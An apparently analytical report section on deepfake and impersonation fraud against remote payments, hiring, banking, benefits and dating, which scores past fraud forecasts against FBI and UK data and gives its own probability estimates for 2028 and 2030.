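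Secrecy and rank may be the hardest obstacles. Fraudsters invent confidential takeovers because secrecy discourages questions, and an employee may not want to delay an urgent request from the chairman. A company can remove that choice by having its payment software hold every large transfer to a new recipient until someone records a call-back. An honest company would occasionally lose a deal because of a day's delay, but the delay would also give banks time to stop a fraudulent payment.

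### North Korea's remote workers

A remote job offers an impersonator a salary and access to the employer's systems. Since at least 2019, North Korean workers have taken such jobs at US companies to earn money for their government. According to an indictment the Justice Department described, workers in one scheme used forged and stolen documents, including US passports with a real person's details. Accomplices received the employers' laptops at their US homes and installed software that let the workers log in from abroad. A house that holds many of these laptops is called a laptop farm.

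US authorities have brought a series of cases:

- In June 2025, the Justice Department announced actions in 16 states and the seizure of about 200 computers.
- In November 2025, it announced guilty pleas by people who had helped the workers. The schemes had affected more than 136 US companies and earned over $2.2 million, according to NE Herald's *North Korea’s high-tech crime ring busted*.
- An Arizona woman who ran a laptop farm was sentenced to 102 months in prison. A man who worked with her and others managed up to 871 identities, CyberScoop reports.
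- In October 2026, prosecutors charged 14 people over a scheme that had affected more than 70 companies, according to Staney (2026), in *Candidate Fraud Isn't a Screening Problem*. Investigators searched 40 locations in Texas and seized 187 laptops, SecurityWeek reports.

The $2.2 million averages only about $16,000 per company, but that excludes the value of stolen data and the cost of removing an intruder. The workers have also extorted employers, as the Justice Department has repeatedly warned.

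AI can help such workers write applications and get through interviews, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA says malicious actors are using it this way. But the prosecutions mostly describe stolen identities and paid accomplices. Staney reports that on the day of the October charges, the FBI warned that the networks were paying Americans to attend interviews, verify fraudulent identities, and complete drug tests and fingerprinting. An employer can then interview a real person with real documents and end up with someone else doing the job.

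### How common are fake applicants?

Surveys by companies that sell identity or background checks give very different answers.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| HYPR, September 2026 | 500 US HR executives | 98% had experienced candidate fraud |
| Checkr, 2026 | 3,000 hiring managers | 86% of organizations had at least one case in a year |
| Entrust, October 2026 | 1,000 IT and security leaders | Just over a quarter had experienced or investigated it in the past one to two years |

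*Most Fraudulent Hires Receive Credentials Before Detection* (Coker, 2026) reports the HYPR results, Staney reports the Checkr results, and *Should HR be involved in managing workforce identity risks?* (Tilo, 2026) reports the Entrust results. The results probably differ partly because different groups answered. HR staff see applicants who lie on a résumé or use a false name, while the IT department may never hear about those who fail an interview.

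None of the three figures gives the share of applicants who are fake. Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 is fake, every company gets 2,000 applications a year, and each company notices all of its fakes. Then 86% of companies would see at least one a year, as in Checkr's survey. A much higher share of fakes could produce the same result if companies missed most of them.

The 91% figure in Entrust's *Nine in 10 Organizations Hit by Workforce Identity Fraud or Near Miss* (2026) is even less informative, because it includes near misses and covers fraud involving existing employees as well as applicants. The finding that only 39% of respondents felt confident about verifying identity during hiring is more useful, though it measures confidence rather than performance.

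HYPR also reports that 42% of fraudulent candidates start work, and that companies catch 3% of those on the first day and the rest within three weeks. These figures can't include anyone the companies never caught, so the average of 5.73 days before detection is probably too low, perhaps by a lot.

### Meeting the new hire once

Some employers are interviewing candidates in person again. In June 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was bringing back at least one round of in-person interviews, mainly to make sure that candidates had the basic skills. This also helps against impersonators, but worries about AI-assisted cheating can bring back in-person interviews even without fake identities. Other employers are adding fraud-detection software to remote interviews. Staney notes that the vendors HireVue and Pindrop launched such tools in November 2026.

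Whether meeting a new hire in person is worth the expense depends on the job. Suppose one new hire in 200 is an impostor, an impostor does $50,000 of harm, and a meeting stops only half of them because the others send an accomplice. The meeting saves an average of $125 per hire. That would justify a $25 identity check at a nearby office but not a $500 trip. For an engineer who could expose $1 million worth of data, the average savings rise to $2,500, which would justify the trip.

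Requiring only the chosen candidate to come in person costs much less than flying in every finalist, and excludes fewer people who can't easily travel. But the employer still has to make sure the person it met is the one doing the work. Staney argues that the weak point is the handoff from recruiters, who check identity, to the IT department, which later issues the laptop and login. Checkr found that 44% of hiring managers had no written process for checking identity after hiring.

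An employer could check that the person who collects the laptop is the one who attended the interview, then repeat the check on unannounced video calls. An accomplice would have to stay available for the whole job instead of just an hour-long interview. This would make the fraud more expensive even if no software could detect a deepfake.

### Government benefits and dating

The fraud rate Entrust reported for government services was 3.7 times as high in 2026 as two years earlier, the fastest growth of any sector. Agencies have an advantage over most employers because they already hold tax and address records for many applicants, and some can send people to a post office for an in-person identity check. But they can't refuse doubtful applicants as freely as a bank can. Agencies can limit losses by paying in installments. If an agency pays a $6,000 benefit monthly over a year, an impostor gets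 only $500 before the agency can check again.

People who meet through a dating service usually have no prior relationship. In 2025, Tinder began requiring new users in California to take a video selfie, which makes it harder to use a stranger's photos. A scammer can still pass with their own face or pay someone else to take the selfie. Users can fall back on meeting in a public place, but victims often send money before they do. British romance scams involve nearly ten payments on average, so the victim's bank has several chances to intervene after the dating service has failed to stop the scammer.

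### What makes remote decisions defensible

Of these decisions, payment approval involves the largest sums, yet it is one of the easiest to protect. The amount at stake therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a decision can stay remote.

| Decision | Possible loss from one fake | Chance to undo it | Existing relationship | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company payment | Millions | Good for a day or two, then poor | Yes | Call to a known number |
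| Recovery of a bank account | The account balance | Good if the bank delays transfers | Yes | Registered phone or branch |
| New bank account | Hundreds or thousands of dollars | Good if the bank limits early use | Usually none | Signed credential or branch |
| Remote job | Salary and company data | Poor for stolen data | Usually none | Meeting with identity documents |
| Government benefit | Months of payments | Poor for money already paid | Often | Official records or post office |
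| Online romance | A victim's savings | Often poor | None | Meeting in person |

An existing relationship gives the defender a way to verify identity that the impersonator didn't choose, such as a phone number on file or a key stored on a customer's device. Arup and Fideuram had such methods but didn't use them before paying. Their losses are therefore much stronger evidence against approving payments based on a face or voice than against approving them remotely.

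A new customer or employee has no such history with the institution, so someone has to create it. An employer can meet a new hire once and hand over a security key for later logins, so it doesn't have to judge a face each time. The hire could still give the key to someone abroad, so for sensitive jobs the employer would need to meet staff again from time to time, even if they work entirely from home.

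## How accurate have past forecasts been, and what can be forecast to 2030?

Most published forecasts about deepfakes and identity fraud can't be scored, either because they don't define what they predict or because nobody publishes the figures needed to check them. Earlier fraud waves are a better guide. After banks put chips in payment cards, card payments survived and fraud moved to purchases that the chips didn't protect. On that precedent, most remote institutions will probably still exist in 2030, but many will have replaced the checks they use now.

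### Deloitte's $40 billion

In 2024, the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could push US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. Its analysts scored each of the 26 types of fraud the FBI tracks by how much generative AI might help criminals, then assumed a growth rate for each type under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. The $40 billion figure comes from the aggressive scenario. The base case was $30 billion, according to The Daily Hodl (2024), and the conservative case was about $22 billion, according to Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud*.

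Victims reported $12.5 billion in losses of every kind to the FBI in 2023, so Deloitte's $12.3 billion baseline must include nearly all of them, with or without AI. The baseline therefore doesn't support that headline's description of the whole $40 billion as AI fraud. The forecast can be compared with the FBI's totals, assuming steady growth in each scenario.

| Year | Reported to the FBI | Path to $40bn | Path to $30bn | Path to $22bn |
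|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $16.6bn | $16.5bn | $15.4bn | $14.2bn |
| 2025 | $20.9bn | $22.2bn | $19.2bn | $16.5bn |

Halfway through its period, the forecast looks accurate, with losses between the base and aggressive paths. Losses would reach $30 billion in 2027 if they grew by 20% a year, and $40 billion if they grew by 38% a year. They grew by 26% in 2025.

Deloitte's forecast looks much worse as a forecast about AI. Losses from complaints that mentioned AI were $893 million in 2025 and would have to grow 45-fold in two years to reach $40 billion. Deloitte also said AI could make business email compromise much worse, with losses rising from $2.7 billion in 2022 to up to $11.5 billion by 2027. Steady growth toward that figure would have put these losses at $6.4 billion in 2025, but they were $3 billion. Total losses stayed near Deloitte's path largely because of investment scams. Cryptocurrency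 investment fraud alone cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025.

Deloitte also predicts at least $23 billion in US losses from synthetic identity fraud by 2030. The FBI has no category for this fraud, and lenders may record an invented borrower's unpaid loan as ordinary bad debt. Two researchers could therefore reach very different totals for 2030 without either making a mistake.

A later forecast by Deloitte is easier to check because it is based on 20 of the fraud categories in the Federal Trade Commission's public data. Deloitte expects losses from scams in which victims send the money themselves to rise from an estimated $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or about 16% a year. Checking the forecast would still require using Deloitte's categories and adjustments.

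### Gartner's percentages

The research company Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2026, deepfake attacks on face biometrics would lead 30% of enterprises to stop considering such identity checks "reliable in isolation." With 2026 almost over, no published survey establishes whether they have.

Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders and found that 62% of their organizations had experienced a deepfake attack in the previous year. ITPro's *Generative AI attacks are accelerating at an alarming rate* reports that 30% had seen deepfakes used against face biometrics or identity verification. That matches the predicted percentage, but it measures attacks, and the prediction was about trust. Whether a company has been attacked doesn't determine whether it trusts its checks. The prediction was probably right about the direction, since vendors and regulators now recommend several layers of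 checks.

Gartner's most quoted prediction is that one in four job candidate profiles worldwide will be fake by 2028 (Gartner, 2025). The same press release reports that 6% of 3,000 candidates admitted to interview fraud, either posing as someone else or having someone pose as them. The 6% figure isn't a baseline for the forecast, because a real person who sends a friend to the interview may still have an honest profile.

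The prediction also depends on whether each application counts as a profile. If 1,000 honest people send 20 applications each and seven impersonators use AI to send 1,000 each, 26% of applications are fake, although fewer than 1% of applicants are. If applications are counted, the prediction could come true even if most employers never interview an impersonator.

Two other predictions are also hard to check. Gartner's *Why CIOs Can't Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) predicts that AI agents will halve the time needed to exploit account takeovers by 2027, but there is no standard public measure of that time. Gartner (2026) expects that by 2028, 40% of government organizations will have a "TrustOps" team dedicated to fighting impersonation and disinformation. Few agencies use that name, so whether the prediction comes true will depend on which existing teams count.

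### The World Economic Forum's five trends

In January 2026, the World Economic Forum named five trends it considered most likely over the following 12 to 15 months. That period ends between January and April 2027, so any assessment of their accuracy is provisional.

| Predicted trend | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI tools become easier to get and attacks more complex | Plausible, but no agreed measure |
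| Finance and crypto remain the main targets, and other sectors follow | Crypto had the highest fraud rate in Entrust's data |
| Face swaps become more realistic | Likely, though realism alone doesn't show that more of them pass |
| Presentation attacks persist while injection attacks increase | Supported by Persona's and Entrust's data |
| Regulation stays fragmented, then converges | EU wallets are late and the international injection standard is unfinished |

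The Forum seems to have been mostly right, but it predicted that trends already under way would continue. Its forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because it gave no thresholds and said that breakthroughs could shorten the timeline to less than a year and that better safeguards could delay it.

Vendors sometimes give exact numbers, which may be accurate for their own customers but are hard to check against other data. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) reports a projection by Shufti, an identity-verification company, that deepfake identity fraud would rise by 495% in 2026. Entrust reported a 165% rise in deepfake detections.

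### Forecasting platforms

On forecasting websites, each question normally has a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, so it can be scored. Metaculus, which combines the estimates of many volunteers, has resolved at least three questions about deepfakes:

- In Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022), 211 forecasters gave a 75% chance that such a deepfake would reach a major news source's front page in 2023. It did.
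- In Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023), 187 forecasters gave a 1% chance that a politician in a G20 country would blame a deepfake for a major defeat before 2025. None did.
- In Metaculus' *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*, 81 forecasters gave a 20% chance that a deepfake of a 2018 candidate would get two million views. None did.

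These final probabilities look good, but forecasters could update them until the question closed. Metaculus also publishes a score averaged over the life of each question, where 0 means always answering 50% and 100 means always being certain of the right answer. A score of s is equivalent to giving the correct outcome a constant probability of 2^(s/100 − 1).

The scores were 30.8, −51.7 and 63.2, equivalent to assigning the correct outcomes probabilities of 62%, 35% and 77%. On the election question, forecasters did worse than a coin flip on average, even though they ended at 99% for the right answer. They seem to have expected a politician to make the accusation and changed their minds as the deadline approached. Three questions are too few to judge the platform, and none was about the cost of verification.

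Manifold, where people bet play money, has more relevant questions but few participants. In *Will AI impersonation on social media cause a minimum of $50M+*, six traders gave a 74% chance that reported losses would reach at least $50 million in 2026. Only losses that Fortune 500 companies publicly blame on AI impersonation through social media count. That forecast looks far too high, because businesses of all sizes reported to the FBI only $30 million in losses from AI-related email compromise in 2025.

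The deadline mattered a lot in another market, Manifold's *Which social media platforms will implement proof-of-humanity measures before 2026?*, where traders gave Reddit an 11% chance. Reddit announced its checks for suspicious accounts in March 2026, less than three months after the deadline.

### What happened after chip cards

Payment cards are the best-documented comparison. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a thief who copies the card's details can't make a working duplicate. Chips replaced the signature, which is a check based on appearance, with something closer to a credential.

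Counterfeit card losses in Britain have fallen by 95% in 20 years, according to UK Finance. Total card fraud losses also fell at first, from a peak of £610 million in 2008 to £341 million in 2011, Action Fraud reports, but they were back up to £566 million by 2017, according to *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019). Nearly three-quarters of the 2017 losses came from purchases made online, by phone or by mail, where the card's chip doesn't help.

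People were also spending more on their cards, so fraud hardly changed relative to spending, going from 7.4 pence per £100 in 2010 to 7.0 pence in 2017. In Australia, it nearly doubled over the same period, from 3.8 to 7.5 cents per A$100. Thieves there could keep using counterfeit cards at cash machines until the machines accepted chips too, and counterfeiting then fell sharply.

The United States kept the magnetic stripe as a backup when it adopted chip cards. Chips handled less than 5% of in-person payments on credit and most debit cards in 2015 and nearly 90% in 2022, according to the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. Yet counterfeit fraud on debit cards using networks such as Visa and Mastercard cost 9.0 cents per $100 in 2015 and 9.1 cents in 2021. One likely reason is that a thief can make a card with a damaged chip, and the shop's terminal will read the stripe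 instead.

Other US figures are more favorable. American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction* reports that by March 2019, counterfeit losses had fallen by 87% at merchants with chip readers and by 62% overall. These figures include credit cards and end two years earlier than the Kansas City Fed's, so the two sets don't necessarily conflict.

The switch to chips explains only part of the rise in online fraud, which was already growing for other reasons. The Kansas City Fed found that on the other group of US debit networks, fraud in remote purchases rose from 2.1 to 8.5 cents per $100 between 2013 and 2015, before the switch. It rose by less than 3 cents in the next two years and then declined.

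Defenders improved online checks as well. British losses from remote purchase fraud fell for five years in a row to 2023, helped by stronger customer authentication, according to Retail Banker International. They rose 11% in 2024 to just under £400 million, as criminals tricked customers into revealing their one-time passcodes (Credit Connect's *Over £1.17bn lost to fraud in 2024*). That is close to the £409 million lost in 2017.

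Email spam is a less exact precedent. Sending a message to a stranger costs almost nothing, yet email survived because providers learned to filter messages and judge senders by their past behavior. Honest users are still harmed when a filter hides a genuine message. Email, like card payments, stayed open to newcomers, but providers stopped treating them all alike.

These precedents suggest that a new check can nearly eliminate the attack it was designed for, but only if the defender stops accepting the old check. Total losses are more likely to stay level or double than to disappear. The main reason to doubt the comparison is that card counterfeiters didn't get far better tools every few months, as impersonators do now.

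### How quickly credentials could spread

US chip use rose by about 12 percentage points a year, with strong encouragement. From October 2015, a merchant without a chip reader generally had to cover the loss if someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card. Banks also mailed the new cards to customers automatically.

If certified EU wallets launch in mid-2027 and spread at the same pace, about 18% of people will use one by the end of 2028 and 42% by the end of 2030. Even the 2030 figure is far below the roughly 87% at which requiring a credential becomes worthwhile, so most banks would still need the selfie then. Countries could switch much sooner if nearly everyone there already uses an electronic ID, or later if people distrust the wallet.

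Forecasts of adoption can differ widely even when the current number of users is public. Two participants in the RAND Forecasting Initiative forecast how many people would have signed up for World ID by September 1 (apparently 2024). One put the chance of fewer than 4 million at 25%, and the other put it at 95%.

### Ten institutions in 2028 and 2030

The probabilities below are this report's own judgments, not results from a survey or statistical model. An institution counts as viable in its present form if most organizations that run it still mainly use their December 2026 method, and that method is still worth the burden it puts on honest users.

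The estimates of whether a check will last are based on the US switch to chip cards. Gaining 12 percentage points a year, chips would have overtaken the magnetic stripe after about four years. If a check under similar pressure has a 50% chance of lasting four years and the yearly risk is constant, it has a 71% chance (the square root of 0.5) of lasting two. The estimates therefore start at 71% for the end of 2028 and 50% for the end of 2030. They are higher where replacement is slow or fakes do little harm, and lower where a better method is cheap and available now.

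| Institution in its present form | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | Likeliest replacement | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid survey open to anyone with the link | 30% | 10% | Vetted panel or random sample recruited offline | AI agents keep getting cheaper |
| Vetted online survey panel | 80% | 55% | Panel with repeated personhood checks | Renting a member's account costs more than it earns |
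| Forum where new accounts can vote | 65% | 40% | Open posting, but votes only for established or verified accounts | Deletion can't keep up with cheap votes |
| Reviews limited to buyers | 85% | 75% | Reviews weighted by the buyer's history | A fake purchase still costs several dollars |
| Bank account opened with a document photo and selfie | 85% | 60% | Signed credential, with a selfie as backup | Wallets spread no faster than chip cards |
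| Account recovery by selfie or personal details | 60% | 35% | Known device, delayed transfers or a branch visit | Banks bear much of the cost of takeovers |
| Large payment approved on a familiar voice or face | 30% | 10% | Call to a known number and an enforced delay | Companies build the rule into payment software |
| Hiring without meeting in person | 65% | 45% | One meeting before access to sensitive systems | Impostors remain rare in ordinary jobs |
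| Online application for government benefits | 85% | 70% | Shared government login and payment in installments | Agencies keep an offline alternative |
| Dating service with optional verification | 60% | 35% | Selfie or credential required by default | Most users accept the check |

Open-link surveys have the worst prospects among the open services because they pay strangers immediately and count every answer. Vetted panels can spread the cost of checking each member over many surveys, but a real member can still let an AI agent answer.

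Many forums will probably restrict votes before they restrict posts, because this protects their rankings without closing the forum. Reviews limited to buyers should last longer because a seller has to spend money on every fake review.

Selfies will likely remain the main way banks verify new customers through 2028, because too few customers will have another way to prove their identity. Account recovery should change sooner, since the bank already knows the customer and can delay a transfer without waiting for a national digital identity wallet.

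A familiar voice or face is the hardest check to justify as the only approval for a large payment. A call-back costs about $10 and works even against a perfect fake, so the remaining 30% mostly reflects how slowly companies change their habits.

Employers' use of remote hiring will vary by job. The Decoder reports that Cisco and Google are bringing back in-person interviews, but a trip may cost more than it saves when the new hire can't do much damage. Gartner found that 62% of candidates were more likely to apply if an employer required in-person interviews, so the requirement may deter fewer people than employers fear.

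Online benefit applications are likely to survive because governments hold their own records and many applicants can't easily travel. Dating services have a stronger reason to change because scams can cost their users a lot.

If the probabilities are right, about six of the ten will be viable in their present form at the end of 2028 and four at the end of 2030, on average. But the outcomes aren't independent. Cheap agents that can hold a convincing live conversation for weeks would hurt surveys, forums, hiring and dating at once. A low price for renting real people's accounts would weaken even the replacements that depend on credentials. Rules about who pays for fraud, which mattered for chip cards, could matter as much as either of these developments.

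Each of the ten is at least 90% likely to survive to 2030 in some form. For most of them, the greater risk is that honest newcomers will face more delays, refusals and requests for identification.

### Questions that will have answers

Each question below has a source, a date and a threshold, so readers can check whether the forecast is going wrong. The probabilities are again this report's own judgments.

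| Question | Source and date | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI-related losses for 2026 exceed $1.5 billion? | FBI annual report, about April 2027 | 45% |
| Will total reported losses for 2027 exceed $30 billion? | FBI annual report, about April 2028 | 65% |
| Will British fraud losses for 2028 exceed £1.5 billion? | UK Finance annual report, about June 2029 | 20% |
| Will at least 20 EU states have a certified wallet? | European Commission's list of certified wallets, December 31, 2028 | 65% |
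| Will ISO publish ISO/IEC 25456, the standard for testing defenses against injection? | ISO's online catalog, December 31, 2027 | 35% |
| Will Reddit require every new account to pass a human check before it can vote? | Reddit's help pages, December 31, 2028 | 25% |

The FBI's report for 2025 came out in early April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), so the next one will probably appear around April 2027. AI-related losses would have to grow by 68% to pass $1.5 billion, which could happen just because more victims mention AI in their reports. A rise in their share of all losses, from 4.3% to perhaps 10%, would be somewhat better evidence of real growth, but a change in reporting could still explain it.

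The question about 2027 also tests Deloitte's base case of $40 billion. The chance of exceeding that figure is only about 10%, because growth would have to accelerate sharply.

British losses rose by 6% between 2020 and 2025, so a 17% rise by 2028 would suggest that banks' defenses were becoming less effective. That would be a reason to lower the estimates for account recovery and for opening an account with a selfie.

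The wallet question matters most for banks. If fewer than ten states have a certified wallet by the end of 2028, the chance that selfies are still the main check in 2030 should rise from 60% to perhaps 75%. The injection standard has a low probability of publication because it was still a working draft in June 2026 and must go through several more stages. Publication would help buyers compare the checks, but it wouldn't prove that they work.

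Reddit has strong reasons to avoid a universal check, including its users' attachment to pseudonyms. If it adopts one anyway, the 40% estimate for open voting on forums in 2030 is probably too high.
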